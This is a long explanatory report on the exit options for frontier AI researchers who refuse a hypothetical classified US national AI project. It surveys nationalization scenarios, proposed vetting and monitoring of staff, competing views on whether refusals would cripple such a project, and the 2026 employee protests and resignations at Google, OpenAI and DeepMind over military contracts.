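# Exit options for frontier AI researchers who refuse a classified national project

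## What a classified national AI project would ask of researchers

A classified national AI project would be an effort, run or controlled by the United States government, to build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Its results would be secret, and its staff would need government security clearances to see classified information. No such project exists as of December 2026. The most capable models come from private companies called frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose researchers can change employers and turn down work they dislike. If the government nationalized these companies or classified their work, some researchers would refuse to take part. Where they could go, and how the law could hold them or limit their use of what they know, would depend first on what the government asked of them.

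### Why the question is live

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The program's goal would be artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can (Harris and Harris 2025). The recommendation is not binding. *America's Superintelligence Project*, the Gladstone AI study that reports it, says the idea had gone mainstream in June 2024, when the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a manifesto predicting that proposals to lock down or nationalize the labs would reach the president's desk. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy.

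A contract dispute then made the prospect concrete. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) was already using Anthropic's Claude models in classified work, under terms that barred their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion.

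During the standoff the department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force a change in Anthropic's terms, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a blogger who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab. The 1950 law lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate materials, services and facilities. Presidents have mostly used it on heavy industry and physical goods, including steel and ships during the Korean War, medical supplies during the COVID pandemic and, more recently, strategic minerals. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. The power to prioritize orders does not cover employment contracts.

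It is still unclear how the Act could have applied to Anthropic's terms. Hegseth did nearly the opposite by shutting the company out. On March 3 he determined that Claude's use in department systems posed "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Hegseth had also declared on social media that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

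The department had invoked two procurement laws, which is why the case went to two courts. A federal court in California provisionally blocked one designation in March, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Judge Rita Lin struck it down on August 27, ruling that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On September 25, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, finding that the department "had ample support" for seeing a national-security risk. By then the question was nearly moot in practice, because the department was close to finishing its switch to other suppliers, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear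 the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling does not undo the Washington one, because they concern different statutes.

Both suits concern a company's refusal, and neither required a judge to decide what the government may demand of an individual employee. Staff protests and resignations over military work are a separate matter and predate the suits. Still, a researcher who relies on an employer's red lines now knows what consequences the employer can face for keeping them.

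### Three forms the project could take

Most people who have thought about the mechanics of nationalization expect a gradual process rather than a seizure. *Soft Nationalization*, a paper from Convergence Analysis, distinguishes total nationalization, where the state takes full ownership and control, from an accumulation of smaller controls such as inspections, government seats on company boards, and licenses for large training runs. It considers total nationalization unlikely because the parent companies are each worth more than a trillion dollars, their AI labs are tightly bound up with the rest of the business, and policymakers fear losing the pace that private competition brings. These forms of control would change different parts of a researcher's job.

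State ownership would change researchers' jobs the most. The government would buy or seize the labs, or fold their research teams into a federal agency. Researchers would have a new employer, and the agency would set their duties. Pay, shares and job protections would presumably change too. Everyone on staff would have to choose at the same time whether to take the government job or leave. But state ownership does not have to mean weapons work. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes national laboratories under democratic control, serving the public interest, if the two companies fail in the financial markets. Some people who would refuse a secret military program might happily work in one.

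A contractor consortium would leave the staff in private employment. Harris and Harris asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies who should own a national project, and concluded that if one department oversaw it, that would probably be the Department of Energy. Most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside government, doubted that the government could run the project day to day. Harris and Harris therefore expect a public-private partnership in which the labs do the research while officials supervise security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. They also raise the possibility of merging labs and paying investors from the revenue. A merger might change a researcher's employer and would almost certainly change their duties, since one program would replace several competing ones. It would also remove the rival companies that an unhappy researcher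 could most easily move to.

The third form is private work under classification, in which the company keeps its owners and employees and the government makes part of its research secret. On paper, a researcher could keep the same employer and duties, with only clearance and secrecy obligations added. Someone who refused might not have to resign if the company kept enough unclassified work to transfer to. In jhallard's imagined escalation between Anthropic and the government, though, clearance requirements split the workforce and put barriers between colleagues who used to talk freely.

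*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, treats this third form, or something near it, as the most plausible American path. It would come in stages, starting with mandatory reporting and testing, then conditional permission for training runs and releases, and finally classified development in secure facilities. The labs would resemble defense contractors, which stay private but depend on the state and work under security clearances. So far, the United States is at the early end of that range. A 2026 executive order set up a voluntary 30-day channel for labs to give the government access to models before release, with classified testing. Trump has shown interest in public equity stakes in the labs, and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization". The department's use of Claude was also classified, but the government was a customer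 for a finished product, whereas a national project would classify the development of the models too.

### What staff would have to accept

Harris and Harris published the fullest public account of the personnel rules in April 2025, after a year of work and interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Most of their sources are anonymous, and they redacted parts of the text. They lean toward strict measures because they believe Chinese intelligence has already penetrated every American frontier lab. The government has not adopted their plan, but they describe these measures as basic procedure for any government-backed project expected to produce weapons of mass destruction, so the measures are a fair guide to what a secret program would require.

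Vetting would come first, with investigators asking researchers in detail where their relatives live and where they have traveled, then checking the answers against other records. Harris and Harris think the ordinary Top Secret process is too slow and misses too much, including data from the dark web, phone-number analysis and the advertising identifiers on people's devices. They would have private firms run faster checks that the government then certifies. The executive order authorizing this would also let private labs hire and fire people based on the results, to avoid wrongful termination lawsuits.

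Monitoring would then continue for as long as the person stayed. The authors list surveilling staff and their communications, paying attention to mood and trends among employees, running programs to detect insider threats, and having staff hand over personal phones and laptops for review. They concede that these measures invade privacy, slow research and frustrate researchers.

Foreign staff would have the hardest time. A senior researcher at one leading lab, speaking to Harris and Harris, estimated that "well over 50%" of frontier researchers there were foreign-born, including a good number of Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris fear that Beijing can put pressure on anyone with family or assets in China, including US citizens. They would still clear many foreign researchers by expanding the Limited Access Authorization program, which US national laboratories use to hire people from abroad.

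Many people would also have to move. Offices in a dense city are easy to eavesdrop on because spies can hide among ordinary businesses and pick up speech with laser or parabolic microphones. Harris and Harris therefore recommend building on empty land far from urban areas. They admit that people used to downtown San Francisco may not want to come. They guess that many of the best researchers would come anyway, because they see the work as a calling and would hate to be left behind, but offer no survey or count in support.

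Researchers could no longer publish openly on anything the government classified, and the limits would also cover ordinary conversation. Researchers told Harris and Harris that one expert can explain to another, in ten minutes, an algorithmic insight that makes training a frontier model ten times more efficient. On that view, conference dinners and job changes are security problems.

Researchers might also object to the purpose of the work. Harris and Harris want the project to operate against Chinese AI programs from its first day, because they think defense alone could not protect it, and they want it to develop AI systems for denying rivals the same technology. A researcher who joined that version would be joining a weapons and sabotage program. Narrower demands could also be hard to accept. In jhallard's scenario, the government compels Anthropic to retrain a model so that it stops refusing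 requests connected with automated killing and domestic surveillance, and the first to resign are senior alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

### Refusers, people denied clearance, and people who quit

Three groups of researchers could end up outside such a project: those who could join but refuse, those who want to join but fail the vetting, and those who join and later quit. Exit options concern the refusers and the quitters, because the law or an employer might try to change their choice. People denied clearance may end up in the same places, but nobody would be trying to keep them on the project. It is unclear what the government would do about them. Harris and Harris say the project will face "hard choices" over researchers who fail the security bar and that executive powers could help, but they redact the details.

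Researchers who join the project and later quit would still have a duty to keep the official secrets they learned. Those who refuse to join and never held a clearance would leave with knowledge from private employment, which the government might later try to classify.

It would be hard to separate researchers who refused from those who were denied clearance. A researcher with parents in Shanghai might not apply because rejection looked certain, and another might drop out of vetting when asked to hand over a phone. Any count of refusers would therefore partly reflect how harsh the vetting was.

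### The four exits

Researchers who left would have four main options, each subject to different laws. They could join another American AI company, subject to noncompete agreements (contract terms that bar a departing employee from working for a competitor for a time) and trade secret law, which protects valuable information that a company keeps confidential. They could go abroad, where export controls restrict the technical knowledge they may take to a foreign employer. They could join a university or nonprofit institute and keep publishing, unless secrecy law covered what they wrote. The constitutional rule against prior restraint (government orders that stop speech before publication) limits how far secrecy law can reach. Or they could retire on their wealth, which for many is company shares, and so depends on the vesting schedule that determines when they own the shares and on any clawback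 clause that lets the company take them back.

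## Three views of what refusal would do to such a project

How much these four exits matter depends on what would happen to a national project if researchers used them. Some writers expect departures to defeat it. Others think enough good researchers would join whatever their colleagues did, and a few expect the government to make leaving harder. All three views are guesses, because no American government has yet classified a frontier lab's research. But they rest on claims about researchers, money and law that evidence can support or undercut.

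### Departures would defeat the project

The fullest argument is in jhallard's 2026 essay, which is a thought experiment and not a prediction. jhallard concedes that when the stakes are high enough, officials will find the law they need or write it, but argues that even a government that won every legal fight would end up with a lab no longer worth having.

Whoever takes over a steel mill gets a known process along with the furnaces, but nobody has a dependable recipe for a leading AI model. Training runs succeed or fall short for reasons that staff struggle to explain, and labs overtake one another within weeks. Few people have the skills to cope with this, and they specialize in fields as different as model architecture, optimization and numerical stability, so they cannot easily replace one another. They are so scarce that jhallard suggests a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn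 fifty times as much as one at the 75th. They can also change labs at will, because California does not enforce noncompetes.

jhallard says that a surprising fraction of core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so another million matters less to them than the mission, the prestige and interesting problems. This is an insider's impression without supporting figures, but the companies' history is consistent with it. OpenAI recruited top people as a nonprofit that offered them little financial upside. Senior employees then left OpenAI over safety disagreements to found Anthropic, which looked like a poor financial decision at the time. Meta later hired researchers away from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it had still not caught up with the leaders when jhallard wrote.

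The scenario starts from the real dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War and invents the rest. The government first obtains an existing model on its own terms, but competitors surpass that model within a quarter. The government then asks for the newest model, and later orders the company to retrain Claude. A new contract would not be enough, because the model's refusals are encoded in its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The company answers that nobody can compel it to make a product that does not exist.

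That last exchange has a real legal counterpart. Current regulations let a company turn down a priority order for an item it does not supply. *Anthropic and the Department of War* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a comment by Charlie Bullock, who has written about the Defense Production Act, that the exception might cover a demand to retrain Claude but was no "slam dunk". Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, wrote that the answer depends on what exactly the government demands, while in jhallard's story the government wins.

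Refusal slows the project before anyone resigns. People stop working late, communicate more slowly and formally, and write memos to protect themselves. The lab delivers the retrained model, but takes twice as long as it normally would. Then three or four senior people leave within a month. Managers have to reorganize the research teams, and new people take over fragile systems that their predecessors understood partly by intuition. This delays not only the work the government ordered but also the rest of the lab's alignment and safety work, and post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after its main training run.

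jhallard describes frontier labs as far from profitable, valued at around 25 times their revenue, and committed to billions or tens of billions of dollars in computing bills. Investors then start to believe that the state might take the technology, so the lab's valuation drops, raising money gets harder, and the computing contracts start to look unaffordable. The government cannot let the lab fail, because its backers and suppliers include some of the largest firms in the economy, so it guarantees the loans in return for board seats, more reporting and a larger share of classified work. Employees who came for the money leave too, because their shares are worth less than they were promised. Customers move to faster rivals, the lab loses the usage data that would have improved its next model, and the government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

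thezvi, the newsletter of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reached the same conclusion by a shorter route during the February standoff. If the Pentagon had effectively nationalized Anthropic, Mowshowitz wrote, the technical staff would "quit in droves", many would probably go abroad to try again, and the department would be left with a shell. He also thought Anthropic might lose a very large fraction of its employees if it simply gave in.

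Dean Ball, a policy analyst who served in the Trump administration, doubted that Anthropic was a special case, even though it had recruited people partly on its safety commitments. The researchers he spoke to at other frontier labs held similar and often stricter principles about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly opposed mass surveillance of Americans. But speaking against two uses of AI is much easier than resigning, and a national project might not involve either use.

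Some people would leave over less. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Ball said that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota will go to a startup instead. At Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico town where the wartime government designed the atomic bomb, scientists lived on site and the authorities watched their contact with the outside world. A modern project would compete for staff with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese labs. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on secrecy in AI safety research, quotes an interview in which the policy researcher Helen Toner expected that limits on publishing alone would lead a significant number of researchers to work elsewhere.

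### The four end states

jhallard then asks what happens when the government puts pressure on the whole industry, and sketches four places where things might settle.

In one view, the government backs one lab as its champion, probably one that is willing but behind. Rivals cannot compete with state money, so they drop out. The champion gets its resources but no longer faces the competition that kept every lab moving, and the American lead shrinks.

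In another view, several labs compete to be the partner the government finds easiest to work with. Commercial customers still want good models, so ability continues to matter. But the labs sell compliance along with their models and change their safety standards to suit whichever administration is in power, and officials lose track of how good the best models are.

Researchers and investors might also leave for foreign labs, open-source projects, or countries that don't interfere with their work. The government would keep models good enough for its purposes but lose its advantage over rivals. jhallard put the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months in early 2026, so even a short disruption would use up a good part of it.

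In the last outcome, which jhallard considers perhaps the most likely in the long run, the government waits until automated research has made the labs less dependent on people who can leave, and then takes control without a fight.

Only one of these views depends on mass departure. With the champion and the compliant partners, the harm comes mainly from weaker competition and distorted incentives, and could happen even if almost everyone stayed.

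The story also depends heavily on investors. A project funded by Congress would have no share price to collapse, and a project that merged the leading labs would leave customers and staff with fewer rivals to move to. The early part of the spiral is more plausible here, because slow work and forced reorganizations would hurt a government laboratory too.

Events have not yet tested any of this, because Hegseth shut Anthropic out instead of compelling it to retrain Claude. A government can shut out one lab when it has other suppliers, but not if it wants every leading lab inside one project.

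### Enough people would come

Leopold Aschenbrenner takes the opposite view of his former colleagues. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 manifesto *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 a core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure location. He thinks they might be put on the military payroll, but that this isn't necessary. He expects a joint venture in which the labs merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does.

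Aschenbrenner argues partly that people will change their minds. In the 1930s, people mocked Leo Szilard's warnings about an atomic bomb, and his colleagues ignored his pleas for secrecy. Experimental results later convinced most physicists that a bomb was possible, and the government acted. Aschenbrenner expects frightening demonstrations of AI to persuade scientists, executives and officials in the same way, within a short time of one another. He also draws a comparison to March 2020, when the United States went from dismissing COVID to shutting down within weeks. If he is right, a survey of researchers taken in a calm year would be a poor guide to what they would do in an alarming one.

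He also writes that those called to serve will owe it to "the free world" and to humanity to do so. He thinks the life will be bearable because San Francisco already resembles a college town for AI researchers. The same small circle would still work on models together and gossip on weekends, just somewhere less pleasant.

The safety part of Aschenbrenner's argument is the most likely to persuade a would-be refuser. He thinks competition could push private labs to race through the most dangerous period, because no company could slow down alone without falling behind. A merged project, he argues, could use some of its lead over China to test its systems properly. A safety researcher who believed that might see refusing as more reckless than joining. Aschenbrenner claims only that the government would manage the project better than startups would, not that it would manage it well.

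His evidence about what researchers would do is thin, though. He reports that friends in San Francisco had rarely considered a government project, and that most found the idea obvious once they did. But they could expect such a project and still refuse to move to the desert to join it.

Harris and Harris share his optimism, but their evidence is no stronger than his. They say people who believe they are at a turning point in history will put up with annoyance, inconvenience "and even pain" to be there. They also propose reducing the annoyance with government-supported tools that would let people work under strict security without slowing down so much.

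Harris and Harris found mixed evidence in their interviews on whether researchers would join. They heard that executives at some top labs had shut down requests from researchers for tighter security, and those researchers sound like willing recruits. But Harris and Harris also describe a deep aversion at most labs to anything beyond token security measures, and say this aversion sometimes comes from ideological commitments.

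The project might also need fewer people at the remote site than the Los Alamos comparison suggests. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND study on protecting AI models from theft, told AI Frontiers that the strictest security level would apply only to small groups working directly on the most advanced models. Most work in a lab does not require access to a model's full weights. In that case, Ball's engineers could stay in San Francisco while a few dozen colleagues worked at the guarded site. But Nevo was discussing weights, and Harris and Harris worry almost as much about ideas, which people can pass on in conversation. A project that tried to contain ideas would have to restrict many more people.

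Some advocates of public ownership would accept losing researchers. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in their Schneier on Security proposal for democratically controlled labs, would cut pay to civil-service levels, and employees who disliked that "can go elsewhere". They add that this depends on the remaining private labs still being able to pay more, which is doubtful in the market failure that their plan presupposes. Their plan also doesn't involve racing China in secret, and a public laboratory can lose some of its top researchers with less harm than a project that has to win.

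Harris and Harris agree with jhallard that the mission matters more to these researchers than the money. In one account this leads them to resign, and in the other it leads them to join. Both could be right, because people who care most about a mission will join a project that serves it and leave one that betrays it. The number of refusers would therefore depend partly on the project's purpose. Researchers willing to help defend American laboratories from theft might refuse to help sabotage Chinese ones, and the plan from Harris and Harris includes both.

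### The state can narrow the exits

Aschenbrenner envisions willing service, but he also thinks that security will require strict measures for the core team, including extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a sealed facility for handling classified material) and "reduced freedom to leave". He does not explain how the government would reduce that freedom. The phrase could mean anything from a long notice period to a travel ban, and the law treats those very differently.

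Aschenbrenner is writing about researchers on the team, while the redacted executive powers in the Harris and Harris plan are for researchers who fail the vetting. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Harris and Harris have published a plan for researchers who could pass the vetting but decline to join and go home.

The Cairo Review predicts that if employees revolt against defense work, officials will look for statutory tools, leverage through contracts, export controls and security classifications. It does not establish that these tools would prevent an individual employee from leaving.

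Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive branch could use its existing powers to stop a frontier lab from moving abroad. Export rules cover the chips, even when a company ships its own overseas. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, which would cover much of the money and intellectual property involved. Smuggling would not get around the export rules, because smugglers move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier lab would have to move millions. Banks and chip makers that rely on American markets or technology would refuse to help.

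Redwood concedes that these measures probably would not stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but argues that they would arrive with little else. A company that abandoned its American chips, code and model weights would probably fall behind, and what its staff remembered would be unlikely to make up the difference. So the state may not have to stop anyone from leaving, as long as it keeps them from taking these assets. Redwood adds that blocking a company's departure is legally easier than nationalizing it, and so might come earlier. Researchers who waited for nationalization before deciding could find that they were no longer able to leave together as a company.

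The government could also influence people without giving orders. jhallard notes that many lab employees hold work visas such as the H-1B or O-1. Officials could speed up renewals for staff of cooperative companies and tighten the rules for the rest. They could also require clearances for certain kinds of work and grant exemptions to labs they favored. These measures would affect foreign researchers most and wealthy American citizens very little. jhallard warns that interfering with visa holders' prospects might do more damage than seizing data centers.

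As jhallard observes, a government can install a new chief executive, but it cannot make a researcher work eighty-hour weeks. Closing exits would therefore suit a government that mainly wanted to keep knowledge from rivals. If the government needed the researchers' labor, a resentful employee who could not leave might be nearly as great a loss as one who had left. A researcher who refused and retired would deprive the project of labor but, if discreet, would not reveal its secrets.

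### Whether the freedom to leave deserves protection

The argument so far has treated departures as a problem for the government to solve, but other writers want to preserve researchers' ability to leave because it limits what the government can do. In remarks that thezvi reproduces, Ball predicted that administrations of both parties would eventually want to nationalize the labs, and called resisting this one of the central challenges in "the preservation of our liberty". He warned that the United States would effectively stop being a republic if the executive could use near-future AI for any purpose without restriction. Ball objects to state control of the companies, not to the rules on resignation, but that control is harder to complete when researchers can leave.

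*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that authoritarian governments have always depended on enforcers who have families, communities and moral limits. Automated systems have none of these, so AI could free a regime from having to persuade anyone. The essay also notes that classified programs are hard to oversee, citing the National Security Agency's mass surveillance, which the public learned about only through leaks. Its proposed remedy is to publish methods for making AI safe. But if its reasoning is right, the researchers who build the systems would be among the last people whose cooperation such a government needed, and their right to refuse would be more important than that of most employees.

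It is unclear how much researchers could achieve by leaving. A Brookings commentary on researchers' influence over their companies says that a small number of committed employees can affect what a lab builds, because building anything new takes many people. It adds that some have resigned after finding they had too little influence, and that others will take their place, often with similar ideas. Researchers who resign also lose the chance to object from inside the project. If the project is classified, their resignation might not even alert the public, since they would have to keep their reasons secret. Resignation therefore works best as a check before the work becomes secret, when researchers can still explain publicly why they left.

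Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that private power is the greater danger. Without a government project, he thinks, the head of a company with superintelligent AI could plausibly overthrow the government, and an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed. He says special governance arrangements at the labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them, while constitutions, courts and military norms have lasted for centuries. He also wants the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, because Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project.

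One of the norms he relies on is that generals refuse illegal orders. This is also individual refusal, and it protects the public only if the person refusing can bear the consequences. An employee who was constantly monitored and less free to leave would be in a weaker position to refuse. Harris and Harris propose direct channels between technical staff and national security officials, open to whistleblowers, so that company executives cannot filter what the government hears. This might partly make up for the employee's weaker position. It would help a researcher report misconduct by a lab, but would do much less for one who objected to the officials' own orders.

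Aschenbrenner also says that by the time a chief executive could attempt a coup, AI would have replaced most of the lab's employees and their consent would not matter. The same would be true of a government, so any protection the freedom to leave offers would last only while the project needs people.

### Where the views part

These disagreements come down to a few factual questions, some of which depend on one another. One is how many researchers would refuse, but the effect also depends on who they are. In jhallard's account, three or four departures are enough to start the trouble if the right people leave. If losing so few people can cripple a lab, Aschenbrenner's team of a few hundred could be nearly complete and still fail. But the project could lose half its applicants and recover if the know-how is spread widely.

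The quality of the alternatives matters as much. Ball's startup is a real threat only if it can buy enough computing power and the government leaves it alone. Redwood's argument suggests that a foreign employer could face shortages too. Wealthy researchers are harder to pressure because they can stop working altogether.

The law could constrain researchers in two ways, by making them keep working or by restricting how they use their knowledge after they leave. Writers who predict tighter control rarely say which they mean. American courts have treated the two very differently, and the government is much more likely to succeed in restricting the use of knowledge.

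The last question is how long the knowledge stays valuable. If a departing researcher's secrets become outdated within months, the government could safely let people leave after a waiting period, and many of the harsher proposals would lose their justification. Fast aging would also hurt a project that people had left, because its secret ideas would soon be out of date and it would constantly need new ones.

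## What AI researchers have done when asked to do military or secret work

Hundreds of frontier lab employees have protested against their employers' military contracts because of what the Pentagon could do with the models it bought, but very few have resigned. As far as anyone has reported, the contracts did not require employees to get clearances, move to a guarded site or stop publishing, so their reaction is only indirect evidence of how they would respond to a national project.

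### Project Maven and Google's pledge

In 2018 Google was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which analyzed drone footage with AI to help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract and several resigned, as Beatrice Nolan reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

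The protest also led Google to publish AI principles that ruled out building weapons, as well as surveillance that broke international norms. DeepMind, the AI lab Google bought in 2014, had its own commitments, which Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist, lists in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time, has said that the sale agreement barred military and intelligence uses of its technology. In 2018 the lab pledged to take no part in lethal autonomous weapons, and Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean signed the same pledge.

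In February 2025, Google deleted from its principles the bans on weapons and surveillance that staff had won in 2018. It also won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and supplied its Gemini models to three million defense personnel, according to The Next Web. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had made protest harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

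### The letters of early 2026

Anthropic's standoff with the Department of War set off the next protests. By the evening of February 26, 2026, more than 160 Google employees and 40 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The signers wanted their leaders to hold to Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The organizers, who said they belonged to no AI company, verified each signature but let people sign anonymously. The count soon passed 450, with almost 400 from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. It later reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

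Meanwhile, Turner was trying to win over Dean, Google's chief scientist. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), a longer account of his campaign, he says he gathered about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research staff within a day or two for a petition asking Dean to fight for limits on military use. In March, Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Only 18 of the signers came from DeepMind, and Turner had recruited eight of them.

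Few people signed the brief, but it still had an effect. Turner quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the brief added to their worries. A former official told the Times that some in the administration feared Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then back out again.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use on February 28. On March 2, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it added terms barring domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from brokers. The new terms also excluded intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency unless they signed a new agreement. Chief executive Sam Altman apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the time, so it is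 hard to say how much of the change was due to employees.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned on "principle" over the company's Pentagon deal, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (March 8, 2026). She thought that surveillance without a judge's oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization deserved more deliberation. She later called her objection "a governance concern first and foremost", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical 'Lines' Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal*. Hers is the clearest such resignation at OpenAI, but she was a hardware specialist who objected partly to the company's haste, so it is weak evidence of whether the people who train its models would refuse classified work.

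### Google's classified contract

The spring letter at Google is more relevant to a national project because its signers objected to secrecy itself. On April 27 more than 600 employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject all classified military work. More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed a contract for such work at four o'clock that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". It included language against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but legal experts told Nolan that nothing in it bound the Pentagon to those limits.

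The letter grew to around a thousand signatures after Google signed the agreement. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. Google had been the only company in the dispute in 2018, but by this time OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and the government had blacklisted the one lab that refused. Current and former employees said layoffs and automation had also weakened their position.

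Turner left on June 9. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, described himself as unemployed, and now works as an independent alignment researcher. The contract may only have brought his departure forward, since he had already been thinking about leaving and guessed that he would otherwise have stayed a few more months. He wrote that once Google signed, he "just couldn't do any more work". This is one case of the slowdown that jhallard expects before resignations.

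He knew of only one other person who had left over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a Google director responsible for Android security. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* quotes Mayrhofer as saying that he is a pacifist and will not work for militaries engaged in offensive war. Mayrhofer considered strictly defensive work somewhat different, a distinction that would matter to a national project.

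Others may also have resigned over the contract. In August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that "multiple employees" had publicly attributed their resignations to it, but gave no number. It separately reported that several top researchers, including a co-lead of Gemini, had gone to competing labs. Dean left that month to found a startup with three colleagues. Turner welcomed his departure as consistent with his weapons pledge but said no public information tied it to the Pentagon. Some people who left without giving a reason may have been refusing the work, but it would be a mistake to count all such departures as refusals.

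Other objectors stayed. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, said he felt "incredibly ashamed" and wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day (IBTimes UK, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). Turner's essay, published weeks later, still lists him as an employee.

Some of those who stayed tried to organize. In May, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind in Britain voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition. Their demands included an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The union also planned research strikes, in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but offered to meet through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move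 to unionise, offers talks*.

### Signatures compared with resignations

Axios put the workforce of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at nearly 200,000 and OpenAI's at fewer than 10,000. These figures can be used to estimate roughly what share of each workforce took part in the 2026 protests.

| Protest | Signers | Share of all staff | Resignations tied to it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
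| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Thousands | Unclear | Several | Let the contract end |
| OpenAI, joint letter, 2026 | At least 50 (early count) | Over 0.5% | At least 1 | Kept its deal, added limits |
| Google, letter against classified work, 2026 | About 1,000 | About 0.5% | At least 2 | Kept its deal |

The two named departures from Google amount to about one employee in 100,000, or one for every 500 signatures. Even if the "multiple" resignations numbered twenty, there would have been fifty signatures for each.

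These shares understate objection among the people a national project would want. Alphabet's headcount includes sales staff, lawyers and data center workers, while the 250 people who signed Turner's petition to Dean all came from the AI side. Turner describes himself as one of hundreds of research scientists at DeepMind. Some signers were not research scientists, so dividing 250 by the number of research scientists would be misleading, but the objectors clearly made up much more than 0.5% of that group.

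Turner also judged that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but might give way to a few people it could not replace. He avoided relying on a large group because Pichai could break it up, for instance by offering retention bonuses. So he concentrated on Dean, who signed the brief but took no visible step to stop the contract. Because the final terms contained no binding limits, Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave. But Dean may have threatened to leave without success, so nobody outside the company knows whether one irreplaceable person could have stopped the deal.

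### The autumn campaigns

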